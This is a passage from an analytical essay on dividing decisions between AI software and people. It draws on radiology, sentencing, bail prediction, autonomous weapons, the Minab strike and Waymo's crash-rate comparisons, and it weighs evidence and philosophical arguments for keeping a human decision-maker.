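The Córdoba strategy divides the scans between radiologists and software. Unlike in ordinary human review, the radiologists don't check the scans the software clears. Dividing cases this way can produce better decisions than having a person check everything, even if the person is no more skilled.

The lender's software in the earlier example makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Suppose 16 of them are among the 800 cases it marks as high-confidence, and 84 are among the 200 it marks as low-confidence. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 cases, and reverses 40% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct decisions, leaves 105 mistakes. If she checks only the 200 low-confidence cases with the same skill, she fixes about 34 mistakes and adds 6, which leaves 72. In the same total time, she can also spend five times as long on each case, so she might well do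 better.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the software's evidence with their own, most X-ray cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. How many should go to people depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a missed diagnosis would be very harmful, people should take part in about half of the cases, usually without the software's help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged radiologists to adopt a "division of labor", as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports.

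Evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Experimenters who divided the work may also have chosen different tasks from those who didn't, so the finding isn't settled and more experiments are needed. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed the division of work in advance.

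Dividing cases between software and reviewers depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, it made high-confidence errors on 16 applicants, whose files no reviewer will see. The pneumonia model would have sent asthma patients home in the same way. A lender or hospital therefore needs another way to find these errors, such as appeals or following up cases that nobody reviewed.

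### Loss of skill

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. A reviewer who relies on software for years may lose the skill that made her review useful, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates can't show whether this happens.

The clearest evidence that doctors may lose skill as they get used to software help comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for polyps in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use software that points out possible polyps but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done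 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have been paying less attention when they knew the software wasn't there to help. Either would be a problem for patients, but a change in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

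A hospital could watch for this by having its doctors do some procedures without the software and tracking how much they find, though those patients wouldn't get the software's help. In breast screening, a radiologist who reads only the scans that software flags as suspicious gets less practice with normal ones and may become worse at recognising them. Vara's safeguard is to have radiologists at a site go back to reading every scan when something goes wrong, but a programme that has cut its reading by two-thirds may no longer have enough radiologists, or enough who are in practice, to do that.

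## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Radiologists and software can divide screening scans however works best, because nearly everyone agrees on what screening is for. In a criminal court, though, many people would want a human to decide even if a machine did the job better. Imagining such a machine helps us see whether they have a good reason.

Suppose a jury has convicted Nora, a bookkeeper, of stealing £20,000 from her employer, and a machine will sentence her. Lawmakers have agreed that the right sentence is the one a panel of experienced judges would choose after studying the case for a week. The machine picks that sentence in 97 cases out of 100, and the best judge in the country does so in 90. It takes account of everything Nora's lawyer says, and auditors have tested its explanations and found them true. It gives her 18 months in prison, as a good judge would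 have done for the same reasons.

Nora therefore can't complain about the sentence or the explanation. If she has lost something, it must have to do with who decided.

### Dignity

A judge who sends Nora to prison condemns what she did and takes away part of her life. One view is that only someone who understands what this means should be allowed to do it:

1. A court respects the person it punishes only if whoever decides can grasp what she stands to lose.
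2. A machine can predict the effects of 18 months in prison, but it can't grasp what they would be like, because it has no life of its own to lose.
3. Therefore a machine can't punish Nora with respect, even if it chooses the right sentence.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that "dignity" is clear enough to support an argument for such a right. A survey of US Supreme Court opinions found that the justices used the word in five senses. Huq's more serious objection is that human decisions can be undignified too. An official in a busy court or benefits office may judge someone in a few minutes, in public, and may dislike her. Some people would find a machine less humiliating. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq suggests that people claiming benefits might feel the same way.

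A defender of the dignity argument can accept all of this. A judge who sentences Nora in four minutes without looking up hasn't grasped what she stands to lose either. But then the argument supports giving judges enough time as much as it supports having human judges, and it doesn't justify a system that keeps its judges but gives them no time. It also applies mainly to punishment. A parking fine hardly condemns anyone, so it is difficult to see why the person who issues it must understand the driver's life.

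People might also value taking part in a decision for its own sake. Huq is sceptical, partly because most American defendants take part through a lawyer. On this reading, the right to counsel mainly protects their choice of who will speak for them. Huq adds that the preference for a human decision-maker may be temporary, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

### Judges who could stand trial

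Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their argument on democracy. They hold that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a defendant, for example, knows that she could be on trial herself one day. In their view, citizens who judge one another on these terms are governing themselves. A machine can't steal or go to prison, so a court that lets it sentence people puts them under the power of something that the law doesn't bind.

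Their main example is the jury, although they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. They also say that courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the argument would hold even if machines became better than people in every measurable way.

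*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility, the fact that a judge could face the same law, matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things without it. For example, role-reversibility gives a human judge a reason not to apply the law cruelly. An AI judge may not need that reason, because it has no friends to favour or grudges to settle. Lawmakers would also have a reason to write humane rules for an AI judge, because it could sentence them under those rules.

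Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-government is valuable in itself, not just as a way of restraining judges. But a country whose elected lawmakers approved the machine and are subject to its decisions still seems to govern itself to a large extent. Role-reversibility, the possibility that the person judging could be judged in turn, is also uneven among people, since a well-paid judge is very unlikely to stand trial for benefit fraud. The argument works best for juries, whose members come from the same public as the defendants.

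### Exceptions and mercy

Now suppose that Nora's employer had been withholding wages, and that she took exactly what her colleagues should have received and gave it to them. Sentencing rules might cover the amount stolen and the breach of trust, but probably nobody who wrote them thought of this. The argument from discretion is that:

1. People who write rules can't foresee every case.
2. Applying a rule to a case that its authors didn't foresee can be unjust.
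3. A machine can consider only what its developers prepared it to consider.
4. Therefore a person must be able to recognise exceptions and depart from the rule.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. *A quality of mercy is not* (2025), a study of AI for healthcare, found that developers' early choices about what to represent limited what the system could support and excluded important ethical considerations.

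A points formula can consider only what its developers prepared it to consider. This is much less true of a language model, which can read Nora's account of the unpaid wages and discuss why they matter. If the panel of judges would have reduced her sentence, a machine that failed to do so would have made an error. Recognising exceptions is therefore a question of accuracy, though it is hard to test because test designers cannot deliberately include cases that nobody has thought of.

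Mercy means giving someone less punishment than she deserves. UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2026 lecture in which Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy will be much harder to automate than justice because legal rules can't fully explain it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez go further and call it "impossible, even in principle, to automate". If a machine were programmed to take six months off the sentence of every parent of young children, the reduction would no longer be mercy, because those parents would be entitled to it. Reducing sentences at random wouldn't be mercy either, because chance would decide who benefited.

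Not everyone thinks courts should show mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice and a product of "morally dangerous sentimentality", though the paper also lists defenders such as Martha Nussbaum. The discretion that lets judges be lenient also allows harsh sentences. In 2005 the Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm, as binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and by one estimate being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

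Huq also points out that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of receiving it can't support a right to a human judge. Whether a court system should leave room for mercy is a separate question. A compromise would let the machine set the sentence and a pardons board reduce it. But prisoners would then have to ask for mercy separately, and pardons have become rarer in the United States. Nora's chances might therefore be worse than in front of a judge.

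### Who answers for a wrong sentence

The machine still gets 3 sentences in 100 wrong. If it keeps a man in prison for two years too long, he may want to know who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody, and called this a *responsibility gap*. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe the argument and the debate that followed. In outline:

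1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight when a machine goes on learning after its release.
3. The machine isn't responsible either, because it can't feel guilt or suffer punishment.
4. Therefore nobody may be responsible for the harm it does.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He also argued that when the weapon is fully autonomous, the programmer, the commander and the machine cannot fairly be held responsible.

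Other scholars, whom Lima and colleagues cite, deny that there is a gap. They regard even a self-learning algorithm as a tool whose behaviour comes from the decisions of its designers and users. This seems mostly right about the sentencing machine. The ministry that installed it knew that about 3 sentences in 100 would be wrong, and is responsible for accepting that. Developers also freeze many models before release, so the point about continued learning doesn't apply to those models. But there is no person who made this particular mistake and can be asked about it.

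It isn't clear how much it matters whether someone can be blamed for a mistaken decision. A prisoner who successfully appeals a human judge's sentence gets a shorter one, but he generally can't sue the judge. He could also appeal a machine's sentence, and the state could compensate him without blaming anyone, much as product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. If people also want someone to answer for the mistake, a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility, as Champagne and Tonkens have proposed for military robots. Some makers of self-driving cars have made a similar promise about accidents.

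A court might instead keep a judge to sign the machine's sentences. If she has no time to study them, she fills the gap only by taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green objected to human oversight rules partly because they let agencies shift blame in this way. Lima and colleagues worry that companies could also shift blame to the software, since people in experiments blamed an algorithm that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a judge. They also worry that companies could blame the person the decision is about, by claiming that an explanation had given her control over the result.

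### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Having some reason to want a human decision doesn't mean people should have a right to one. The best example in support of a right may be Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

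Huq replies that a right has to be judged by its effect on everyone, not just on Taylor. Some people who were correctly refused, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will also win, so review may add more errors than it removes. Preferring people can do harm in other ways too. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

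Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards, though Huq leaves much of the detail for later. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This right would have helped Taylor if it had forced the agency to fix its background checks. If hers was one of the few errors left in a good system, she would still have needed somebody to correct her record.

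Huq thinks machine learning is good at predictions but unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, at least for the foreseeable future. On this view, a machine could estimate Nora's risk of reoffending, but it shouldn't decide how much punishment she deserves. This objection depends on what machines can do, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that matched the panel of judges. Anyone who would still object to the sentencing machine needs one of the other arguments.

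### What people say they want

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Google, the polling company Ipsos and PixelInsight held five three-hour workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The 60 participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. In each case they compared more accurate systems with ones that offered more explanation, oversight or opportunity to appeal.

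Participants' preferences depended on the decision. In stroke cases, many wanted speed and accuracy, and one Finn remarked that a good explanation is little comfort "if you're already in a casket". Several were happy for a machine to issue a parking or traffic fine without an explanation or a human judge. They wanted people to make decisions that involved moral judgement or personal qualities, such as whether an applicant would fit into a team. They also associated human decision-makers with compassion and respect.

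Participants also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call *negotiability*, which is being able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria even when the data are right and the decision is correct. For example, someone whose child has had an accident might ask a lender to overlook the missed payments that followed. An American participant saw it as an advantage that she had called her credit card company at 11:00 and again at 1:00 and got two different answers. Another participant preferred a system that was only 75% accurate for identifying suspects, because its results would be too unreliable to use as evidence.

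This is close to what defenders of mercy have in mind, and it has the same weakness. One participant spoke fondly of the Old West, where a bank manager might lend to a man because he knew the man's family. People whose families the manager didn't know would have done less well. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often automate decisions to remove this kind of inconsistency.

The study had only 60 participants, too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers didn't report how people voted. The workshops took place in late 2019, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their circumstances and express sympathy. Participants who thought of AI as rigid might be less sure of that now, though they might still object that the sympathy wasn't real.

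### Weapons and meaningful human control

Requiring a human judge might keep some defendants in prison for months longer. The harm could be greater in war, where a human soldier might kill more civilians than an autonomous weapon would. But the reasons for wanting a human are also strongest in war, because the person whom the weapon kills can't appeal, and a soldier can spare an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill.

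Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must remain under *meaningful human control*, but they disagree about what this requires. Suppose a commander releases a group of drones over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with instructions to destroy any tanks they find. On a strict interpretation, someone must approve each attack, while on a looser one, the commander has enough control because she chose the area, the time and the type of target, and knew what else was likely to be there. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition necessarily requires a person to approve every attack.

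A US Defense Department directive, as revised in 2023, instead requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. Judgement can also come before launch, so the commander could satisfy the directive without being able to call the drones back, if she had good grounds for releasing them. This standard is more flexible than a requirement of control, but harder for an outsider to check.

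In November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that the discussions could form the basis of a future agreement on autonomous weapons. The talks ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The states left open whether the rules will be binding. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed this. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

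Huq suggests that keeping a human involved may also limit how many attacks an army carries out, because removing people makes each attack cheaper. If a human role did this without seriously harming the war effort, there might be an obligation to keep it.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who had been involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers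 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released them.

The available information about AI's role comes from the press. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished review, blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was only one of the reported causes and the Pentagon hasn't publicly blamed anything. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Maven targeting system recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this is only his opinion.

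The companies involved have an interest in the matter, and they have said little that would settle it. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

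Suppose Petraeus is right. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 people (an invented number) had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, or longer if analysts had prepared many of the targets before the war. But if the file described the school as a military building, an officer who saw only the file would probably have approved the strike even with 29 minutes to review it. To catch the mistake, she would have needed a recent image of the site or someone who knew the town, and time to consult them.

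A final human decision of this kind lets investigators identify who approved the strike. But that officer may not deserve most of the blame if other people let the intelligence go out of date, cut the staff who might have noticed, and set the pace of strikes. She could also sign without anyone having understood the danger to the children in the building. Requiring a recent image of every target would do more to address both problems, but it would probably mean fewer strikes a day, and commanders would have to accept that.

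The rules that states agreed to draft in Geneva might not cover a case like this. They concern weapons that can identify and attack targets with some degree of autonomy, whereas Maven reportedly recommended a target that a person then approved. A treaty that only required a human to approve each attack would have permitted the strike on Minab, if Petraeus is right about who made the decision.

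## How to compare a machine's accuracy with a person's

Many people who want a human judge would accept a machine that reads scans or drives taxis if it is at least as accurate as a person. "As accurate as a person" has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen which person to compare the machine with, which errors to count and how heavily, which cases to test them on, and what to treat as the right answer. Any of these choices can change whether the machine or the person is rated more accurate.

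### Which errors, and how much each one matters

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease and 100 of them are ill. A human reader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, while a machine has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The last column shows what would happen if nobody read the tests and everyone got a negative result.

| | Human reader | Machine | Clear everyone |
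| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people missed | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 198 | 99 | 0 |
| Total errors | 223 | 149 | 100 |
| Total if each miss counts as 10 errors | 448 | 599 | 1,000 |

The machine is more accurate than the human reader (98.5% against 97.8%), but it misses twice as many patients who have the condition. Clearing everyone would be more accurate than either, even though it would miss every patient with the condition.

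To compare them properly, one has to decide how much worse it is to miss a patient than to alarm a healthy person. If a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the reader's errors do as much harm as 25*w* + 198 false alarms, and the machine's do as much as 50*w* + 99. These are equal when *w* is 3.96, so the reader is better if *w* is more than about 4. If *w* is below about 2, clearing everyone does less harm than either, so the test isn't worth doing. A developer who reports only accuracy has in effect set *w* at 1, which hardly anyone would choose for a serious disease.

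This comparison may also be unfair to the machine, because its threshold can be adjusted. Suppose the developers lowered the threshold until the machine also found 75 of the 100 patients. Whatever the value of *w*, the reader would be better if the machine's specificity were now 97%, which would mean 297 false alarms, and the machine would be better if its specificity were 98.5%. Matching one of the two rates first can therefore settle a comparison without agreement on how bad a miss is.

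### Which cases

If the same reader and machine worked in a specialist clinic where 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill, and their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the reader would make 430 errors and the machine 590. The reader would then do better even when *w* is 1. At that value of *w*, the reader does better whenever more than about 3.8% of the people are ill, because the machine's extra misses then outnumber the false alarms it avoids.

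The dispute over COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, such as age, sex and previous offences, while COMPAS uses 137. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled answers were right for 67% of the 1,000 defendants and COMPAS was right for 65.2%, a statistical tie.

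COMPAS and the crowd were about equally accurate, but they made the same prediction for only 69.2% of the defendants. For the other three in ten, the prediction depended on which one a court used. It follows that both were right about 507 people and both wrong about 185, while only the crowd was right about 163 and only COMPAS about 145. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed between groups. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* explains that COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The crowd showed much the same bias.

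Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) challenged the result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, pointing out that Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was right, which judges rarely find out. Also, nearly half of the defendants had been rearrested, so participants who expected about half to reoffend would have been roughly right about the rate. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and gave feedback to only some of the participants.

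With the original cases and with feedback, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, almost the same result as before. The researchers then asked about rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. Participants expected far too many arrests, even though they had all been told about the 11% rate.

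Anyone could achieve the 89% by predicting that nobody would be rearrested, so Lin and colleagues also checked how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In one test, participants read ten additional facts about people on probation, such as whether they had a job or a drinking problem. The half whom participants rated as riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, another risk tool, and 80% for a simple logistic regression. A random half would have included 50%. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed the participants'.

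Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings, but the two experiments are compatible. People can match an algorithm when they have a few useful facts and quick feedback, and they do worse than the algorithm when they have many facts and no feedback. Courts are closer to the second situation. Neither experiment tested judges, although Lin and colleagues cite other studies in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

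Dressel and Farid's result also depended on whether they compared COMPAS with a crowd or an individual. The 67% is the accuracy of a crowd's combined answers, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out. The average participant was right 62% of the time, slightly less often than COMPAS. The individual figure is more relevant because one judge usually makes a bail or sentencing decision.

### What counts as the right answer

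The records in the COMPAS dispute show only whom the police arrested, so nobody knew who had committed another crime. Popular Science gives the example of a Black person and a white person who commit the same crime after leaving prison. The Black person is more likely to be arrested. If a judge and an algorithm both rate the two people as equally likely to reoffend, the judge and the algorithm are both right, but may be marked wrong about one person when their predictions are checked against arrests. An algorithm that learned to predict arrests may even score higher on this test than a judge who was better at predicting crimes.

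A different problem arises when the answers counted as correct are human opinions, as in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray study, which used a panel of specialists. If the software had detected something that the whole panel missed, the researchers would have had to count it as an error. By this standard, a machine can score higher than an individual doctor but not higher than the panel.

Sometimes the correct answer is unknown for many of the cases. When New York judges set bail, state law requires them to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back, so researchers have outcomes only for defendants the judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the *selective labels* problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. A label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict.

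They illustrate it with gang tattoos, which a judge can see but the records leave out. To add invented numbers, suppose that 40 of 100 young defendants have such a tattoo and that all 40 would miss court if released, as would 6 of the other 60. The judge jails the 40, so the records have outcomes only for the other 60, of whom 10% missed court. An algorithm that rates every young defendant as a 10% risk will pass any test on those records, but if the court followed it and released all 100, 46 would miss court. This differs from the asthma case, in which every patient had an outcome but treatment had changed it.

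### How Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 New York defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on some of the cases and tested it on others.

The researchers have to guess the missing outcome only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did, and he couldn't have missed court if he had been jailed.

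Kleinberg and colleagues avoided guessing altogether by comparing lenient and strict judges who had similar cases, a method Angelova and colleagues later used to study judges' overrides. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61%. Starting with the defendants the lenient judges had released, they let the algorithm choose more people to jail, riskiest first, until the total number jailed matched that of a stricter group of judges. Then they compared the algorithm's results with those of the stricter judges.

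The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing the full 6.6 points more. The stricter judges had jailed many low-risk defendants while releasing others who were much riskier, rather than simply jailing the next riskiest people.

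To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If so, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without more missed court dates. They then tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. The first gain shrank to 58% of the original estimate and the second to 44%. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the lack of data on how jailed defendants would have behaved probably doesn't explain all of it.

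The 25% cut was in missed court appearances in New York, but people sometimes describe it as a cut in crime because the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court there. In the same simulation, rearrests fell by 11%. The algorithm beat judges who already had some statistical help, in the form of a recommendation from a six-item checklist. It also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a few bad judges can't explain the result.

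These simulations assume that judges would follow every recommendation. The comparison was possible because the law gives New York bail decisions a single purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a good prediction of reoffending wouldn't show that an algorithm could improve sentencing, because judges also have other aims when they sentence, as they did with the young defendants in Virginia.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

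Crashes are easier to count than crimes, but fatal ones are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show that its driverless cars are no more dangerous than this, a company could drive them without a death for so many miles that cars with the 2013 death rate would very likely have killed someone.

If the chance of a death on each mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

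(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 ÷ *F*

With *F* at 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same thing for injuries would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

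The 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars caused no deaths. After one death they would need about 435 million miles, and after two about 580 million. These distances would show only that the cars are no worse than people. If the cars were really 20% safer, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving them safer. It takes longer to find out whether a machine or a person is better when their performance is closer.

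The human death rate changes too. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, fell to 1.09 in 2013 and was 1.20 in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. At the 2024 rate, 250 million miles without a death would be enough to pass. A company could therefore pass more easily because people drove worse.

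### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published enough data to compare its cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records of human crashes in the same areas, on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that involved any injury, a serious injury or an airbag going off. The largest reduction was in injury-causing collisions between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less common (the plausible range was 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common, though some types are too rare for the study to rule that out.

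The researchers work for Waymo, so an independent study is especially useful. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only the kind that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

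Waymo's own figures now run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to the institute's estimate, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. But the two sources differ considerably city by city.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with injuries, to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
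| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin difference may mean little, because Waymo began limited operations there only in 2024 and the institute had few miles to work with. The columns count different kinds of crash over different periods, but the human benchmark probably also explains part of the San Francisco gap. In Waymo's data, its cars had similar rates of injury crashes in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars compare so much better with human drivers in San Francisco mainly because the human rate there is so high.

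### How the human benchmark is made

Human crash rates vary by area. Waymo's cars spend a lot of time in busy districts, so comparing them with a whole county's drivers would make them look less safe than they are. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues report that in San Francisco this weighted human crash rate was below the county average when Waymo was testing in quieter areas, then rose to more than 30% above it as the service expanded. A company that tested only on quiet streets and compared itself with the whole county would look safer than it was.

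Waymo lacks data on when people drive, so its comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also leaves out motorways. None of the cities has much snow, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

Reporting rules distort the comparison in the other direction, against driverless cars. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents to the federal regulator, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS removed about a quarter of the reports from all companies because they were not real crashes, were not on public roads or happened while the automation was off. It judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for a person to report. Many people don't report even those, so the institute's comparison may still make driverless cars look slightly worse than they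 are.

Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Crash rates for machines and people also need to use the same unit. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in the United States, but because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, 3.3 vehicles were in a crash per million miles. A self-driving taxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the company look nearly twice as dangerous relative to people as it is.

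The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Suppose that drunk drivers cause 40% of deaths but drive only 2% of the miles (the 2% is invented for illustration). The death rate per mile for everyone else is then about 61% of the average. A self-driving car 20% safer than the average driver would be about 31% more dangerous than a sober driver.

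In its research on avoiding collisions, Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, a sober driver who is watching the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. It also lacks public data on taxi drivers, who might be the most natural comparison for a robotaxi. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses Calo's question about whether the human has the latest safety features. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people in recent models, so the choice between those two benchmarks makes little difference, at least for injuries.

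### What is known about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their test also requires no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

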